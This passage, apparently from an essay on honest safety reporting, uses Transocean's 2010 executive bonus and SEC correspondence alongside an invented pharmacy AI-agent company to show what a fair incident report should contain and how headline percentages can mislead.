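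The two measures together determined a quarter of the top executives' annual bonus. The potential-severity rate of 35.35 beat the target of 38.0 and earned 134.8% of the target payout for that measure. Without the worst accident in the company's record for that year, the rate would have been 33.5, which would have earned about 159% by the same formula. The accident therefore lowered this payout by about 24 percentage points, or 3% of an executive's total target bonus.

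The pay committee did cancel the payout for the injury rate on the chief executive's recommendation, which cut his safety bonus from $239,232 to $139,378. But it had cancelled the whole safety payout for 2008, after two deaths, and the entire bonus for 2009, after four. The SEC asked why the 11 deaths in 2010 had led to a milder response. Transocean replied that the 2009 deaths had occurred within a short time in four regions, and pointed to the better statistics for 2010.

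According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, an executive conceded that some of the proxy statement's wording "may have been insensitive". In August, Transocean (2011) proposed a revision that dropped the boast and noted only that both rates had fallen. The SEC's staff still wanted past death counts and a comparison between the Deepwater Horizon and the other rigs. Transocean's (2011) November version includes three years of death counts. It also has a sentence giving the range of rates for individual rigs, from zero to 677.7, without identifying the rig with the highest rate.

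### What a fair report contains

Suppose pharmacies use a company's AI agent to handle customers' requests, and the company announces that "99.7% of incidents were minor". The table lists what a fair report would include, with invented entries for this company.

| Item | What to publish | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by grade | The number of events in every grade | 11,964 minor, 30 moderate, 6 severe |
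| Exposure | The amount of activity in the same period | 40 million requests in six months |
| Reporting threshold | The rule for recording an event, with the date and effect of any change | From 1 April, also logs garbled messages that the agent corrected itself, which added 7,000 minor events |
| Agreement between graders | The results of blind regrading by outsiders | Panel confirmed all 36 higher grades but raised 3 of 600 randomly chosen minor events to moderate |
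| Potential severity | A second count, by what could credibly have happened | 11,799 minor, 150 moderate, 51 severe |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each important rate | 0.15 severe events per million requests (0.06 to 0.33) |
| Detection probability | The share of planted test cases that monitoring caught | 80 of 100 staged severe errors |
| Severe events | What happened, who was harmed, what failed and what has changed | Six accounts, with three causes |

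The 99.7% is correct, but it depends on which events were counted and how they were graded. Without the 7,000 garbled messages, the share of minor events would have been 99.3%. The regrading suggests that about 60 of the minor events should have been moderate (3 in 600, applied to 11,964). That would raise the number of events above minor from 36 to 96 and lower the minor share to 99.2%. On these estimates, the company and the panel agree on 99.5% of events, but kappa is only about 0.54.

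The panel found no severe events among the 600. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the minor events could still be severe. That is about 60 events, ten times the number of severe events the company reported. It should therefore regrade more of the minor events, beginning with the 45 that caused no severe harm but could have.

Monitoring caught 80% of the staged errors, so six recorded severe events suggest that seven or eight happened. Because both figures are uncertain, the number could be from about 3 to 18. Real errors may also be harder to spot than staged ones.

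Readers learn the most from the accounts of the severe events. For nine days in March, a faulty update made the agent ignore cancellations, and four patients went to hospital after taking medicine their doctors had cancelled. A fifth patient received medicine meant for someone with the same name. In the sixth case, an urgent request for insulin sat in a queue over a weekend. Four of the six events had the same cause, so they weren't independent, and the interval in the table is too narrow. A pharmacy can also act on these accounts, for example by having its staff check cancellations after each update.

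The company could then replace its headline with this one: "In six months our agent handled 40 million requests. We recorded six severe incidents, and we probably missed one or two more. In five of the six, patients were sent the wrong medicine or medicine they should have stopped taking." The 99.7% can go further down, next to the counts.

### Two objections to full disclosure

Companies may fear that such a report would alarm the public. Twelve thousand incidents sounds like a lot, and a company that publishes that number could lose customers to a rival that publishes only a percentage.

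A bare count can mislead as badly as a bare percentage. Publishing the exposure alongside the count fixes this. For example, 12,000 incidents in 40 million requests is about one in 3,300, and nearly all of those incidents were trivial. A harder problem is that a company that reports its incidents can look worse than a rival that doesn't. One company can't solve this alone, but a regulator can by requiring the same table from every company. Some details should stay out of public reports, such as patients' names or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

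Reassuring statistics can backfire. Barr called Transocean's claim the corporate public relations blunder of the year, though that is only one case and plenty of flattering statistics probably go unnoticed. Some alarm is also useful. Pharmacy staff deciding whether to keep the agent need to know that four patients ended up in hospital, even if the news worries them.

The other objection is that if every minor event leads to an inquiry, staff will stop reporting them and the organisation will lose its early warnings.

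This is a serious concern, but rewards and penalties probably deter reporting more than attention does. At Transocean, rig managers filled in the incident reports that determined the points, subject to review, and the points affected executives' pay. If eight incidents that could have killed someone had gone unreported in 2010, the payout for the potential-severity rate would have risen from 135% to 150%. Nothing in the company's letters suggests this happened, but a bonus scheme shouldn't reward managers for not filing reports that could prevent a death.

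Organisations can reduce the problem by leaving minor events out when they calculate bonuses and league tables, and by having someone other than the reporter's boss grade them. They also don't need to investigate every minor event. The invented company could log its garbled messages automatically and save its inquiries for the six severe events and the 45 that could have been severe. Its staff would then have little reason to hide a trivial error, and a report of a dangerous one would get a prompt response.
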